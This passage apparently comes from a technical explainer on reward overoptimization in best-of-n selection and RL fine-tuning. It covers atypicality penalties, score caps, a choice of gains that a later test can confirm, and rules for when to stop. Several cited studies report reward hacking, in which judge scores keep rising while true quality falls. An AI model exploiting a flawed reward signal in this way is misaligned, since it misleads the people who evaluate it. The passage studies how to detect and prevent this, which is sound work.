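The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones it worked best without the judge. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the judge ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Typical answers tend to follow the format, so favoring them helps even if the penalty doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

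Larger networks predicted the judge's features better but led to lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers, which made those answers harder to detect. The method also can't correct a judge that is wrong about ordinary answers, and it penalizes answers that are unusual because they are better.

Capping the judge's score is simpler. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this on a method that uses a reward model to steer each token as the model writes. Without a cap, stronger steering raised the reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. A tight cap prevented that drop. In best-of-n, a cap would only create ties among the top answers, and picking randomly among those is a mild form of soft selection.

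### Choosing a gain that a later test can confirm

A team may also care whether it can show that its gain is real. Suppose it will test one of two checkpoints against the starting model on 400 new prompts. The bold checkpoint should win 55% of comparisons, with no ties. The cautious one changes few answers, so it should win 8%, lose 2% and tie the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, the expected gains over 50% are 5 points and 3 points, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The bold checkpoint has about a 52% chance of showing a statistically significant gain, and the cautious one about 97%.

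Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, give a method for making this trade-off. They calculate each possible policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error in the later test. They then find the policies for which neither can be raised without lowering the other, and the decision maker picks among those.

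A test of the new method used data from a trial that had sent pharmacy customers one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model predicted that giving each person the best message for them would raise vaccinations by 20%. On held-out data, the estimated gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The new method found a policy with about the same estimated gain, but the result was statistically significant. For about half the customers, this policy chose randomly among several promising messages, which kept it closer to the original trial and made more of the recorded outcomes useful for evaluating it.

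The other main test used simulated refugee placements, and nobody seems to have tried the method on language models. Most language model teams need it less because they can test new answers directly. It might suit a company that randomly assigns users to several models and records which users were satisfied.

### When to stop

You can't tell from the selecting judge's scores that selection has gone too far, because best-of-n's win rate by that judge keeps rising even as the loss in true quality grows (*Privacy Without Regret*, 2026). A low KL divergence doesn't rule out the problem either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, with a KL divergence of only about 0.007 nats.

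A team should plot two curves against selection strength, which can be n on a doubling scale or the checkpoints in order. One is the gain according to the selecting judge. The other is the gain according to people, or to a holdout judge that the team has checked against people on the same model's outputs. The second curve decides what to do:

- **Still rising:** Stronger selection is improving the model. Continue if the improvement is worth the cost, and report the second curve.
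- **Flat while the first rises:** Further selection adds only overstatement. Use the weakest setting on the flat part.
- **Falling while the first rises:** Selection has gone too far. Return to the peak, or try a more cautious method.

A falling gold score is a reason to stop, but a widening gap between the training and gold curves is not, since in the Gaussian case the gap widens forever while quality improves. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, near step 240. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

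One lower score may be noise. If true quality is flat and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six, and four will be one time in 24. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run only after several consecutive declines in a separate evaluation, and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule stopped 1.5% of healthy runs early. Because the best checkpoint is still selected by its score, the team needs to score it again on unused prompts for the final report.

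For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need a long series of scores. With 32 answers per prompt, it compares the average true quality of the four that the judge ranks highest with the average of all 32. If the top four are worse, one can choose a limit on n using half of the prompts and test whether it helps on the other half. In their data, the check predicted fairly well where a limit would help, but no better than the judge's ordinary ranking accuracy.

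Before choosing a selection strength, the team should have people compare its answers directly with those from the next weaker one, such as best-of-64 against best-of-16. About 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 5-point preference. If people show no clear preference, the team should use the weaker setting, which uses less compute and is less affected by the judge's errors.
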